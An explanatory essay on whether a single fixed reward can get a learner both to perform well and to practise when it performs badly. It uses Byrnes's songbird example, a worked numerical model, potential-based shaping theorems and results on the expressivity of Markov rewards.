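# What a fixed scalar reward can and cannot induce in learners that allocate their own effort

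## The practice problem: rewarding a skill and the time spent on it

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a number for the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever tends to bring higher numbers. The number is the reward, and the rule that computes it is the reward function. Engineers train game-playing programs and robots this way. Many neuroscientists think parts of animal brains work similarly, though they disagree about how closely.

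A learner that allocates its own effort often makes two choices at once. The performance choice is how to carry out an activity, and the time choice is which activity to take up and for how long. If one reward has to shape both, it may improve one choice while making the other worse.

In his post *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes (2021) illustrates the difficulty by asking the reader to imagine designing a songbird's brain. The brain already contains a circuit that grades the bird's song. The bird learns from reward during its lifetime, and the designer has to choose the reward.

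The obvious reward is a quality rule, which pays more the better the song sounds. This suits the performance choice, but the bird also decides how to split its day between singing and other activities, such as foraging. Under the quality rule, a bird that sings terribly gets very little reward from singing, so foraging looks like the better use of its morning, even though this is the bird that most needs to practise. For the time choice, the designer would want a need rule, which makes practice more rewarding the worse the song sounds.

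The need rule works poorly on its own, because a bird that receives this reward throughout its brain maximizes it by singing badly. Adding the quality rule to it doesn't help. If song quality is a number q between 0 and 1, and the bird receives q for quality plus 1 − q for need, the total is always 1, however well it sings. The practice problem is this conflict between rewarding good performance and rewarding practice most when performance is poor.

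A fixed scalar reward is one number per step, computed by a rule that does not change during learning and sent to the whole learner. It induces a behaviour if the learner settles on that behaviour because of the reward. When it fails to induce what the designer wanted, the cause might be that the reward is a single number, that its rule is fixed, that it reaches every part of the learner, or that the learner doesn't look far enough ahead. The songbird case combines these possible causes, and separating them takes a little formalism.

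### How reward shapes behaviour

A learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions, where a state is the learner's information about its current situation. The mapping can be a simple lookup table or involve an elaborate search. The bird's policy covers both of its choices, since "stop singing and look for seeds" and "raise the pitch of this note" are both actions.

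Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, note that states and actions are often long lists of numbers while the reward is always a single one. They also state what they call the reward hypothesis, that maximising the expected total of such a number can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. The total is the return. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual definition:

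$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here R is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A reward a hundred steps after the next one has a weight of about 0.00003 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.37 at γ = 0.99. If a fine song comes only after a hundred steps of dull practice, a bird with γ = 0.9 will give it almost no weight when choosing what to do.

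The learner can't observe its future rewards, so it keeps an estimate of them for each situation, called the value. It corrects the estimate with a reward prediction error, which in its simplest form is the reward received minus the reward expected. Byrnes's *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an earlier post, gives the version that most algorithms use, leaving out discounting for simplicity:

Reward prediction error = (reward just now + value now) − previous value

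Byrnes gives the example of a chess position that looks bad, with the queen exposed, but leads to a very good one two moves later. The prediction error is positive, so the player rates similar positions more highly next time. The idea became famous in neuroscience through Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys. Unexpected juice produced a burst of dopamine. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the burst came at the light, and when Schultz then withheld the juice, dopamine fell below its usual level when the juice was due. Chen and Goldberg (2020), in *Actor-critic reinforcement learning in the songbird*, compare a singing bird that unexpectedly hits the right note to a thirsty monkey that gets unexpected juice.

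The expected level in this calculation is a baseline, which the learner subtracts from the reward so that only the difference from usual counts. Subtracting it lets the songbird's performance choice improve from any starting point, but doesn't help with the time choice. Even a dreadful singer that practises under the quality rule gets useful guidance, because a slightly better attempt beats its own average and the bird becomes more likely to repeat it. The time choice compares the expected returns of practising and foraging, and subtracting the same baseline from both doesn't change their order.

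*Principles of Robot Autonomy* separates model-free methods, which find good policies by trial and error alone, from model-based methods, which learn a model of the environment and use it. A model-free bird comes to expect rewards from practice only by practising and receiving whatever follows, whereas a model-based bird can work out the consequences of a plan before trying it. But an ordinary model of the environment is not enough for the practice problem. It might predict where the seeds are and when the hawk comes, but not that the bird will sing better next month if it practises today. A learner is far-sighted here only if it counts how today's choice changes its much later rewards, including through its own improvement. It can be short-sighted because its discount factor is low, because it has no model, or because its model treats its own skill as constant.

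The need rule might be unnecessary for a far-sighted bird. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved and leave the learner to find out how. They warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Practice is a means to singing well, so on this advice the designer should use only the quality rule and trust the bird to discover that practice improves its singing.

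One reader defended roughly this position in the comments under *Reward Is Not Enough*. In the reader's example, the bird tries singing for two minutes and earns 1 unit of reward in the first and 2 in the second. The total is small, but a learner that has often seen such patterns continue will expect 3 in the third minute, and may spend some time finding out whether the reward could reach a million units a minute. The reader argued that evolution took a shortcut by giving birds separate rewards, and that a learner with enough time and computing capacity could do without them. Byrnes answered that he didn't follow the example and asked what reward function it assumed. The reader later withdrew most of the comment, saying it had assumed a perfect reward signal.

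The point about the bird still seems to hold despite the withdrawal. Under the quality rule, a bird that extrapolates its own progress has a reason to practise while it still sings badly. How strong that reason is depends on the bird's discount factor, how quickly practice improves the song, and what foraging would have earned in the meantime. We can vary all three in a numerical model. But Byrnes has in mind an actual bird, which probably extrapolates much less.

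### The remedies Byrnes rejects

His first candidate is to reward the bird for the rate at which its song improves, which gives a beginner plenty to gain. His objection is that a bird that sings badly and improves very slowly would find practice barely rewarding, even though singing matters enough that it should keep practising for long hours. Increasing the reward for a given improvement doesn't obviously help. A reward large enough to keep a slow improver practising would make singing crowd out feeding whenever progress was fast, and a bird on a plateau would still receive nothing because it isn't improving at all. The objection is a good one if the bird responds only to its current reward, but it has less force if the bird can foresee progress beyond the plateau.

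The next candidate is to reward the thought "I want to be able to sing well". Adult humans have motives like this, as when someone puts up with unpleasant months to get out of debt. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) describes how such motives can override reward. Many people avoid an addictive drug that they expect to enjoy, because they have learned to place a low value on the plan to take it, even though the reward from taking it would be high. A bird with the corresponding motive would practise in order to become a good singer.

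Byrnes doubts that most birds can think about singing well. Even if they could, the genome would need a way to mark that concept as desirable. On his view, most of the brain starts out untrained and learns its concepts during life, so at hatching there is no known place where a gene could target the concept of singing well. He puts "don't die" in the same category, as something that evolution selects for but that cannot serve directly as a reward during an animal's life.

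One possible solution is to stop having the bird choose its actions by learned expectations of reward. Byrnes grants that this would remove the problem and that reasonable people take this approach. He rejects it on the general grounds that he considers reinforcement learning, especially model-based, a very effective way to get about in a complicated and changing world, and thinks it central to how animals learn. This is his weakest rejection for the bird, because a designer could keep reward learning for the notes and hard-wire the practice time, giving the bird an urge to sing every morning that would not weaken however badly it sang.

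Byrnes also considers rewriting the bird's memories after each session so that it remembers practice as more rewarding than it was. He thinks this might work in principle but doubts that anyone could build it without side effects. He doesn't name any, but one would arise if the same memories guide the part of the brain that shapes the song, because the bird would then remember its worst notes as the most rewarding.

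### Two signals

His final solution relies on the fact that different parts of the brain can make the two choices. One part issues the motor commands during the song, and another determines whether the bird sings or forages. The designer can apply the quality rule to the first part and the need rule to the second. Singing badly on purpose then no longer increases the first part's reward, because the need rule doesn't apply to it.

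Byrnes writes that evolution found exactly this solution, and he refers to Fee and Goldberg (2011), *A hypothesis for basal ganglia-dependent reinforcement learning in the songbird*, through his own post, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*. There Byrnes quotes a finding that the dopamine neurons carrying information about song errors are the small minority that connect to the song-producing circuit. This fits a quality signal that goes only to the part that shapes the song, but it doesn't show whether the part that allocates time receives anything like the need rule. On that question, the same passage contains only the remark that birds have an innate tendency to sing, which is just as compatible with a hard-wired urge as with a reward that grows as the song gets worse. In January 2023 Byrnes also added a note to the post warning of important errors, mostly, he thinks, in how he had mapped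 the ideas onto brain anatomy.

In the dopamine post, Byrnes also gives a different argument for separate signals. He imagines a spaceship with one crew member steering and another firing the gun. If both learn from a single score for the whole battle, the gunner will sometimes shoot badly and still get a high score because the pilot flew well. This noise should average out, so both should still learn their jobs, but more slowly than with separate scores. A brain could therefore have separate signals merely because they speed up learning. In the practice problem, the two parts need opposite rewards for the same event, and averaging can't resolve that conflict.

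A second commenter under *Reward Is Not Enough* pointed out that somebody has to set how strongly the need rule competes with hunger. Evolution can find settings that work over millions of birds, as long as the world stays much the same. If the environment or the brain changes, those settings may go badly wrong. The commenter's example is people who freeze a credit card in a block of ice to stop themselves from spending. Byrnes conceded that this was possible, but replied that designers will have to deal with conflicting subsystems whether they like it or not.

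### Three meanings of "fixed"

People who say that a fixed reward cannot solve the practice problem may mean any of three things by "fixed".

"Fixed" may mean that the rule never changes. The quality rule is fixed in this sense even though the bird's reward rises as it improves, because the formula stays the same throughout learning. A teacher who marks more strictly as a pupil improves is not using a fixed rule, unless the rule included the increasing strictness from the start.

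They may mean that the rule ignores history. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Reward for improvement compares today's song with an earlier one, but it is still a Markov reward if the state includes the earlier grade. This fits Sutton and Barto's treatment of the Markov property as a requirement on the state, which must include everything from the past that makes a difference to the future. Whether a rule ignores history therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the current state.

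A "fixed scalar reward" can also mean that the same signal reaches every part of the learner. Byrnes's solution abandons a fixed reward only in this sense. His two rules can stay the same for the bird's whole life, and both are Markov rewards as long as the state includes how well the bird currently sings. Each part still receives one number at a time. Sutton and Barto's textbook framework allows this arrangement, since one robot can contain several agents, with a high-level agent's decisions forming part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. On that description, the bird is two learners, each with its own fixed scalar reward. If Byrnes is right about the bird, the assumption to drop is that both parts receive the same signal.

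### Impossible, or only infeasible

In the heading for the songbird case, Byrnes refers to incentives that a reward function "can't feasibly" induce. This means that no one could use the available signals to build a reward rule that makes the bird settle on singing well and practising enough, even if such a rule exists. For the bird, those signals are the output of the grading circuit and whatever else the genome can detect. Refuting this claim requires a working rule built from those signals, whereas any working rule, however contrived, would refute the stronger claim that no such rule exists.

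A commenter challenged Byrnes on this, suggesting that reward can induce any pattern of incentives given enough time and energy. Byrnes replied that "feasibly" referred to the remedy of rewarding the abstract wish to sing well. In another reply, he said he suspects that for any motivation compatible with what an artificial learner currently knows, some possible reward signal could install it. Nobody may be able to calculate that signal, because it might depend on exactly what the learner is thinking about at that moment. His claim is therefore about whether people can construct a suitable reward, and a proof that one exists would not refute it. He still regards the choice of reward as an open problem, and in late 2025 he published *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, which calls for more research on it.

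A theorem about ideal learners can cover every reward rule of a given kind, which no experiment can do. If it rules out a behaviour for all Markov rewards, tuning the reward values won't produce that behaviour. But an ideal learner maximises its return without error, while a real one may have a poor model of its own progress or never find the best policy. A theorem that a suitable reward exists also doesn't help a designer who can't compute that reward.

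Experiments on animals and people have the opposite strengths. They show how a real learner, with its short-sightedness, behaves under a particular reward, and in animals they can trace which signals reach which circuits. But they can't establish that every other reward would have failed. Finding two signals in a bird's brain would confirm that evolution produced two, but one might still have worked more slowly, or in a bird that looked further ahead. With simulated learners, the experimenter can change the discount factor or split the reward in two while keeping everything else the same, and so find out whether short-sightedness or the single reward was responsible for the behavior.

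## When one reward signal fails and when it works: a worked model

A small numerical model can separate the possible causes of the songbird's trouble. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and do not describe a real bird.

The bird has a skill s between 0 and 1, and starts at 0.1. In each bout of its day, it either sings or forages. Foraging always gives a reward of 0.5. A song has quality q, which is s plus noise that averages zero. The noise makes some songs a little better than usual and others a little worse, and the bird shifts towards whichever kind earned more reward. Each singing bout raises s by 0.01 when better songs earn more, and lowers it by 0.01 when worse songs do. The designer wants the bird to practise until s reaches 0.8, which takes 70 bouts, and then to spend its time foraging.

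At first the bird is completely short-sighted, with γ = 0. It sings if it expects more than 0.5 from singing in this bout, and otherwise it forages.

### Rewards that depend only on the song

Under the quality rule, the reward for a song is q. With skill s = 0.1, the bird expects a reward of 0.1 from singing, so it forages, never practises, and its skill stays at 0.1. It would practise only if its skill were already above 0.5.

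Now suppose the reward for a song is 1.3 − q, a version of the need rule. The beginner expects a reward of 1.2 from singing, and this falls to exactly 0.5 when s reaches 0.8, so the bird chooses how to spend its time as the designer wanted. But a song of quality 0.05 brings a reward of 1.25, compared with 1.15 for a song of quality 0.15. The bird therefore shifts towards the worse song, its skill falls to 0, and it keeps singing badly for a reward of 1.3 per bout.

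A third attempt keeps the quality rule and adds a constant, so that the reward for a song is q + 0.6. The beginner now expects 0.7 and starts practising, and its skill rises because better songs get more reward. But the reward for singing is 1.4 by the time s reaches 0.8, and 1.6 at s = 1, so the bird never goes back to foraging. No other constant works either, because the constant would have to be above 0.4 to get the beginner singing and no higher than −0.3 to make the bird stop at s = 0.8.

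The same thing happens with any reward that depends only on the quality of the current song. If the reward rises with q, the expected reward from singing rises with s, so the bird practises above some level of skill (or always, or never), whereas the designer needs it to practise below some level. If the reward falls with q, the bird can choose correctly when to practise, but it earns more for worse songs.

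A reward rule that rises over one range of quality and falls over another would not do better, provided that learning steps are small compared with the noise. The bird always shifts its singing in whichever direction raises its expected reward, so the expected reward from singing can only go up as it learns. The designer needs that reward to start above 0.5 and end below it. Suppose reward increases with song quality up to 0.8 and is zero beyond that. The bird would improve until the noise pushed too many songs past 0.8, then stay at that level and keep singing indefinitely. A large enough learning step could carry it past the cut-off.

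The proof covers only a short-sighted learner and a reward with no memory of earlier songs. Both restrictions matter.

### Paying for improvement

Let the reward be a multiple of the improvement in skill since the last bout. (In practice the bird would compare averages over several songs, so that the noise cancels.) At a gain of 0.01 per bout, a multiplier of 20 gives a reward of 0.2 and the bird leaves to forage, while a multiplier of 100 gives a reward of 1.0 and the bird keeps practising. The threshold is 50. With a multiplier of 100 the bird practises all the way to s = 1, but the designer can prevent that by counting improvement only up to s = 0.8.

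The capped rule solves the practice problem in this model. It is a fixed scalar reward, and the bird needs no foresight. The proof above doesn't apply, because the reward depends on an earlier grade as well as the current one.

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes objected that a slow improver would find practice barely rewarding. Suppose the bird's gains shrink in proportion to its distance from perfection, from 0.01 at s = 0.1 to about 0.0022 at s = 0.8. Without a cap, a multiplier of 225 makes this bird stop at 0.8. Slower learners need more practice but stop further from perfection, at 0.6 for a bird that learns half as fast and 0.2 for one that learns a quarter as fast.

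With the cap, the designer can use a much larger multiplier. At 1,000, even the quarter-speed bird practises until 0.8, and the full-speed bird still stops there. Practice initially gives twenty times as much reward as food, which doesn't matter in the model because its birds can't starve. A real bird would need some limit on this ratio.

No multiplier will keep the short-sighted bird going through a plateau. Suppose that steady gains of 0.01 a bout stop for 20 bouts at s = 0.4 and then resume. The short-sighted bird leaves when the gains stop, so it never finds out that they would have resumed. Now take a bird that foresees the whole course, with a multiplier of 100 and the cap at 0.8. If it stays, it earns 0.5 a bout less than it would by foraging for the 20 bouts of the plateau, then 0.5 a bout more for the next 40. It will stay if its γ is above about 0.976.

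The designer must also subtract losses. Suppose one careless bout can undo ten bouts of practice. If the multiplier of 100 applies to both gains and losses, a bird that slips from 0.8 to 0.7 and relearns the song gets −10 and then +10. It nets zero over 11 bouts, when foraging would have earned it 5.5. If only gains count, the same relapse earns 10, or about 0.91 a bout, and the bird can repeat it forever. The bird needs little foresight to do this, since a γ just above 0.5 is enough. Noise makes the problem worse. If quality varies from song to song with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the rule rewards every rise from one song to the next, a bird that isn't improving collects about 2.8 a bout.

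In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (recounted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

### The shaping theorem

Reward shaping means adding an extra reward to guide a learner, while still judging it by the original one. The bicycle shows that the extra reward can change what the learner ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe in this respect. They assign a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state s, and pay the learner for the change in potential when it moves from s to the next state s′:

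$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that adding F to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The reason is the same cancellation as in the bird's relapse. Over T steps, the discounted sum of F is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. As T grows, the first term on the right vanishes and leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

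The γ in F must be the learner's own discount factor. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that in a task without end the potential must be bounded, and that in a task that ends the final term must not depend on the learner's actions. Designers usually meet this last condition by setting the potential to zero at the end. Klassen's version for γ = 1 also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state that the learner can't leave and where it earns no further reward.

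The theorem also has a converse. *Robusta* (2021) restates it as follows: if F does not have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with F added is optimal without it. The converse guarantees only that such a case exists, so a particular bird in a particular environment may do perfectly well with an extra reward of another form.

The improvement reward is nearly of this form, with Φ(s) = 100s, but it lacks the γ. Splitting it shows what that omission does:

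$$100(s' - s) = \big(100\gamma s' - 100s\big) + 100(1-\gamma)s'$$

By the theorem, the part in brackets does not affect which policy is best. All of the incentive comes from the remainder, which rewards the bird's skill level at the end of every bout, whether it sang or foraged. At γ = 0.99 the remainder is s′. One bout of practice permanently raises it by 0.01, which adds 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.0 to the total discounted reward, the same amount the short-sighted bird gets at once. So the improvement reward gives every bird the same incentive to practise, however far ahead it looks, provided the skill lasts.

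With the missing γ put back, the reward could not make a bird with that discount factor practise even one extra bout. It could make a more short-sighted bird practise more, because the formula would no longer match the bird's own discounting. Klassen notes that if the designer sets the potential of each state equal to the best return the learner could get from there, the best return under the new reward is zero everywhere. The best action in any state then gives an average reward of zero, and every worse action gives less. A bird with γ = 0, which considers only its next reward, would therefore make all the right choices, about its notes as well as its time.

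So a suitable fixed scalar reward exists even for the most short-sighted learner, as long as the state includes the bird's skill, but it can be hard to find. In one of the grid mazes on Klassen's slides, a move succeeds 80% of the time, so the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is a decent estimate of the number of moves remaining. For the song, the designer would have to know how fast this particular bird will learn and what each level of skill is worth over the rest of its life.

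A designer might not need to deliver such a potential as reward. Bahrpeyma describes Wiewiora's 2003 result that, for a simple learner that keeps its estimates in a table, potential-based shaping works like starting with different estimates. Such a bird could hatch with a high estimate of the value of being a skilled singer. The equivalence holds only if the learner chooses by comparing its estimates, so that adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change its choice. It also doesn't automatically extend to learners that generalise from one situation to another.

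Later work relaxed the requirement that the potential be fixed. Bahrpeyma sets out Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 extension, in which the potential can change during learning without altering the optimal policy, provided each step uses the old potential for the state the learner leaves and the new one for the state it enters. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the same for a potential that depends on the whole history of states. Such extensions are easy to get wrong. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how one group devised a way to turn any Markov reward into a changing potential, and another group later showed that the conversion can alter the optimal policy. Where these extensions hold, neither a changing rule nor a memory adds any incentive by itself for a far-sighted learner, and the best policy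 stays the same as long as the reward keeps the potential-based form.

### Grading against a moving average

Another rule with memory avoids the multiplier. Let m be a running average of the bird's recent songs, and let each song pay

$$(q - m) + (1.3 - m)$$

The average comes from past songs, so it is fixed before the bird starts to sing. Within a bout, a better song therefore always gets more reward, which is right for the performance choice. Across bouts, m follows s, so the expected reward is about 1.3 − s, which is the need rule. This reward falls from 1.2 at the start to 0.5 at s = 0.8, so even a completely short-sighted bird practises, improves and then stops.

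This works because subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average direction of learning, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action the learner tried (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A good baseline also makes learning less noisy. Weaver (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, finds that the best constant baseline is, in the limit of an unbiased estimate, the long-run average reward. The bird's designer can likewise steer the time choice without disturbing the performance choice, by adding to the reward anything that the current song can't affect.

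The arithmetic needs to be corrected for lag. If m moves a tenth of the way towards each new song, it trails a steadily improving bird's song by 0.1, which makes the reward for practice 0.2 too high. The designer would have to lower the constant from 1.3 to 1.1 to get the bird to stop at 0.8.

Now suppose the bird looks ahead. Today's song affects tomorrow's m, so the condition on baselines fails for this bird. Staying at s = 0.1 gives a reward of 1.2 per bout forever, while getting better eventually brings the reward down to 0.5. Economists call this incentive the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good work raises the standard they will have to meet later. We can calculate how much foresight the bird needs before it holds back. Singing better by some amount x adds x to the reward now but raises m afterwards, and each unit of m lowers the reward for every later song by 2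 until its effect on the average fades. If m moves a fraction α towards each song, the total loss is 2αγx/(1 − (1 − α)γ), which exceeds x once γ is above 1/(1 + α). With α = 0.1, the limit is about 0.91. The bird sings its best when γ is below this limit, but gets more reward by staying bad when γ is above it. A slower average raises the limit, but then m lags further behind and the bird stops practising too late.

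Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave simulated learners a reward with similar components. It combined the reward from the task with two comparisons, one with what the learner expected from that action and one with a fixed aspiration level. In many environments these learners did better than standard ones, but they did badly when the aspiration was too high or the options were very similar. Part of the benefit came from dissatisfaction, which pushed the learners to try something else. The bird's rule uses the gap between performance and aspiration in the opposite way, to keep the bird singing. How much a comparison with one's own standards encourages practice therefore depends on which activity gets the bonus.

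### A bird that looks far ahead

The commenter under *Reward Is Not Enough* who imagined a bird extrapolating its own progress had something like the plain quality rule in mind. Suppose the bird knows that each bout of singing will add 0.01 to s. Its first song earns 0.4 less than foraging would, it breaks even after 40 bouts, and after 90 it reaches s = 1 and earns 0.5 a bout more than it could by foraging. With future rewards discounted by γ per bout, singing is worth starting if γ is above about 0.98. So foresight can get a bad singer to practise under the quality rule, as the commenter said, but it doesn't get the bird to stop once it sings well, because singing then earns more than foraging.

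The designer can fix that by rewarding later performances and not practice. Let the bird give a short performance after every bout, whether it has practised or foraged, and let the performance pay its quality, up to a maximum of 0.8. Practice itself pays nothing. A bout of practice costs the bird the 0.5 it could have earned by foraging, and adds 0.01 to every later performance. It is worth it if

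$$0.01\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = 0.01\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 0.5$$

which means that γ must be above 50/51, or about 0.98. Such a bird practises until its skill reaches 0.8 and then forages, because further practice would add nothing. It has no reason to sing badly at any point. One fixed reward is enough here, and the need rule is unnecessary, because the bird works out for itself that practice is worth most while there is still a lot to gain.

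In general, if foraging yields a reward of p and a bout of practice adds g, then γ must exceed p/(p + g). Halving the food reward lowers the threshold from 0.98 to about 0.96, while reducing the gain per bout to 0.001 raises it to 0.998. If 1% of each gain wears off with every later bout, the threshold rises from the original 0.98 to 0.99. Even a bird that doesn't discount at all needs more than 50 performances ahead of it, so an old bird has no reason to start practicing.

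Practice brings no reward, so the bird can't use reward to tell which notes were better. It has to judge each attempt by what that attempt implies for later performances, and a high γ doesn't help with this unless the bird has a model of its own learning.

For birds with γ between 0.91 and 0.98, neither of the last two rules works. These birds look far enough ahead to gain from keeping their average low, but not far enough to practise for later performances. Making a short-sighted learner slightly more far-sighted can therefore make the outcome worse.

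### Separate signals

In the model, Byrnes's two-signal solution gives a reward of q to the part of the brain that shapes the song. The part that allocates time gets 1.3 − q for a singing bout and 0.5 for foraging.

A short-sighted time part practises until s reaches 0.8 and then stops. A far-sighted one can foresee that practice will reduce its later rewards, which is what ruined the running-average rule. But the time part can't make a song worse; it can only decide when each bout of practice takes place. The rewards for the 70 bouts are 1.20, 1.19, 1.18 and so on, always in that order, and each is larger than the reward for foraging. Delaying a bout doesn't increase its reward, and discounting makes the delayed reward worth less. So the time part does best to practise straight away, at any discount factor.

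The argument fails if skill fades without practice. Suppose each foraging bout lowers s by 0.01. A patient time part can then alternate between singing and foraging, keep the skill near 0.1, and average a reward of about 0.85 per bout. At a skill of 0.8, both activities yield only 0.5. The time part still can't sing badly on purpose, but it can keep the skill low by foraging instead of singing.

The song part can also cause problems if it looks ahead. It earns q only while the bird is singing, and the singing stops when s reaches 0.8. By holding the skill at 0.79, it would keep the time part practising and earn 0.79 a bout indefinitely. Rewarding it with q − m instead removes this incentive, because a song part that stays at the same level then earns nothing. This is another improvement reward. When m moves a tenth of the way towards each song, q − m is ten times the change in m, so gains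 and losses cancel as before.

Separating the signals therefore removes the conflict for short-sighted learners, and doing so requires no knowledge of the learning curve. It also removes the conflict for far-sighted learners if neither part can gain by influencing what the other does. The table gives the results for all the rules, assuming steady gains of 0.01 a bout and no fading unless otherwise noted.

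| Reward for singing | Which bird it works for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| q | None | Beginners forage; birds with γ above about 0.98 start singing but never stop |
| 1.3 − q | None | Worse songs earn more |
| q + 0.6 | None | The bird never stops singing |
| 100 × improvement up to 0.8, minus losses | Short-sighted and far-sighted | Short-sighted birds leave on a plateau or when gains fall below 0.005 a bout |
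| 100 × improvement, gains only | None reliably | Relapsing and relearning pays; noise alone can pay |
| Potential-based, with the potential equal to the best achievable return | Even γ = 0 | The designer must know the value of every skill level |
| (q − m) + (1.3 − m), corrected for lag | γ below about 0.91 | More far-sighted birds stay bad |
| Quality of later performances, up to 0.8 | γ above about 0.98, with a model of its own learning | Other birds never start |
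| q − m to the song part, 1.3 − q to the time part | Short-sighted and far-sighted | If skill fades, a far-sighted time part neglects the song |

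## Theorems on which behaviours a reward function can express

In the worked model, a suitable reward existed even for the most short-sighted bird, but that result concerns only one bird and one goal. Sutton's reward hypothesis covers every goal people might have, so if it is true, some reward must capture "sing well, and practise most while you sing badly".

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) accept that a designer could in principle get any behaviour by choosing a reward for that behaviour. Their bolder hypothesis is that designers seldom need to, because a capable learner pursuing one simple reward in a rich environment will pick up perception, memory, language and social skill along the way. A squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it stored them and mislead its rivals. Even a reward of +1 for each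 round pebble could lead a learner to study the tides and found a pebble-collecting company. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. Earlier researchers had set separate objectives for openings, shape and endgames, but AlphaZero became good at all three by learning to win.

On this view, practice is one more ability that serves the reward. The far-sighted bird in the worked model practised for this reason, but it had to look far enough ahead and have a model of its own learning. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee that a learner will develop these abilities or how much experience it would need, and they concede that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

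Byrnes wrote *Reward Is Not Enough* partly as a reply to Silver and colleagues, and his main complaint is that they don't clearly separate learning within a lifetime from evolution. If the learner is evolution and the reward is reproductive success, he finds their claim trivial, since evolution did produce perception and language. If the learner is an animal's brain and the reward is its dopamine signal, he thinks the claim is mostly false. Brains also learn by prediction, contain circuits that genes fix in advance, and send some reward signals only to particular parts. He expects the answer that such a brain is still a reinforcement learner, only a more sophisticated one. He would accept that, but he didn't read the paper as making that claim.

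Silver and colleagues briefly draw the distinction near the end of their paper, so the complaint is a little too strong. They suggest that fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from an internal reward may explain how it becomes an adult's. But if the internal reward differs from reproductive success, evolution or a designer has to find a good one, which is the practice problem again. A harsher reply in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismissed the hypothesis as almost too vague to mean anything and as resting on repeated assertion.

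The original reward hypothesis is easier to test, because mathematicians can define "goal" and "reward" and look for a goal that no reward fits.

### When acceptable policies bring an unacceptable one with them

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner, Bob, only through a Markov reward. They consider three things that Alice might mean by a task:

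- a set of acceptable policies;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions. An example is "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or just get to the subgoal in under twenty".

A reward realises a ranking if the returns are in the order Alice wants. It realises a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal and every other policy has a lower return. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which the acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each one has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

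They prove that for each of these kinds of task, there are tasks that no Markov reward realises. Their examples need only two states and two actions. For the songbird, let the states be morning and evening, and let the bird either sing or forage in each. It then has four policies: SS (sing both times), SF (sing in the morning only), FS (sing in the evening only) and FF (never sing). The return V of each policy is the reward for its morning choice plus γ times the reward for its evening choice, repeated every day with the usual discounting. It follows that

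$$V(SS) + V(FF) = V(SF) + V(FS)$$

because each side contains each of the four rewards exactly once.

Suppose the designer wants the bird to sing at least once a day and doesn't mind when. Then SS, SF and FS are acceptable. If all three have the same return, then by the equation FF has it too, so a bird that never sings does just as well. A reward of 1 for singing and 0 for foraging meets the looser standard, since FF then has the lowest return. But SS has the highest, so a bird that maximises its return will sing both times.

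No Markov reward on these two states can express "exactly once a day". SF and FS would both have to beat SS and FF, which would make the right-hand side of the equation larger than the left. The equation holds at every discount factor, so foresight doesn't help.

In the other type of counterexample, the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the learner never reaches. This matters less in practice because the policies produce identical behaviour.

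Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists and constructs one if it does. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

1. List the "fringe", meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action in a single state.
2. Compute how often each acceptable and each fringe policy visits every state, with later visits discounted.
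3. Look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and put them ahead of every fringe policy by a margin ε, making ε as large as possible.
4. If ε is above zero, return those rewards. Otherwise, report that none exist.

The fringe is enough because any unacceptable policy that was also optimal would be reachable from an acceptable one by changing one action at a time, with every policy on the way optimal as well. The first unacceptable policy on that path belongs to the fringe. For "exactly once a day", the fringe is SS and FF. Each must trail SF and FS by at least ε, so adding the two conditions gives

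$$V(SS) + V(FF) + 2\varepsilon \le V(SF) + V(FS)$$

The two sums are equal, so ε cannot be above zero, and the algorithm reports that there is no such reward.

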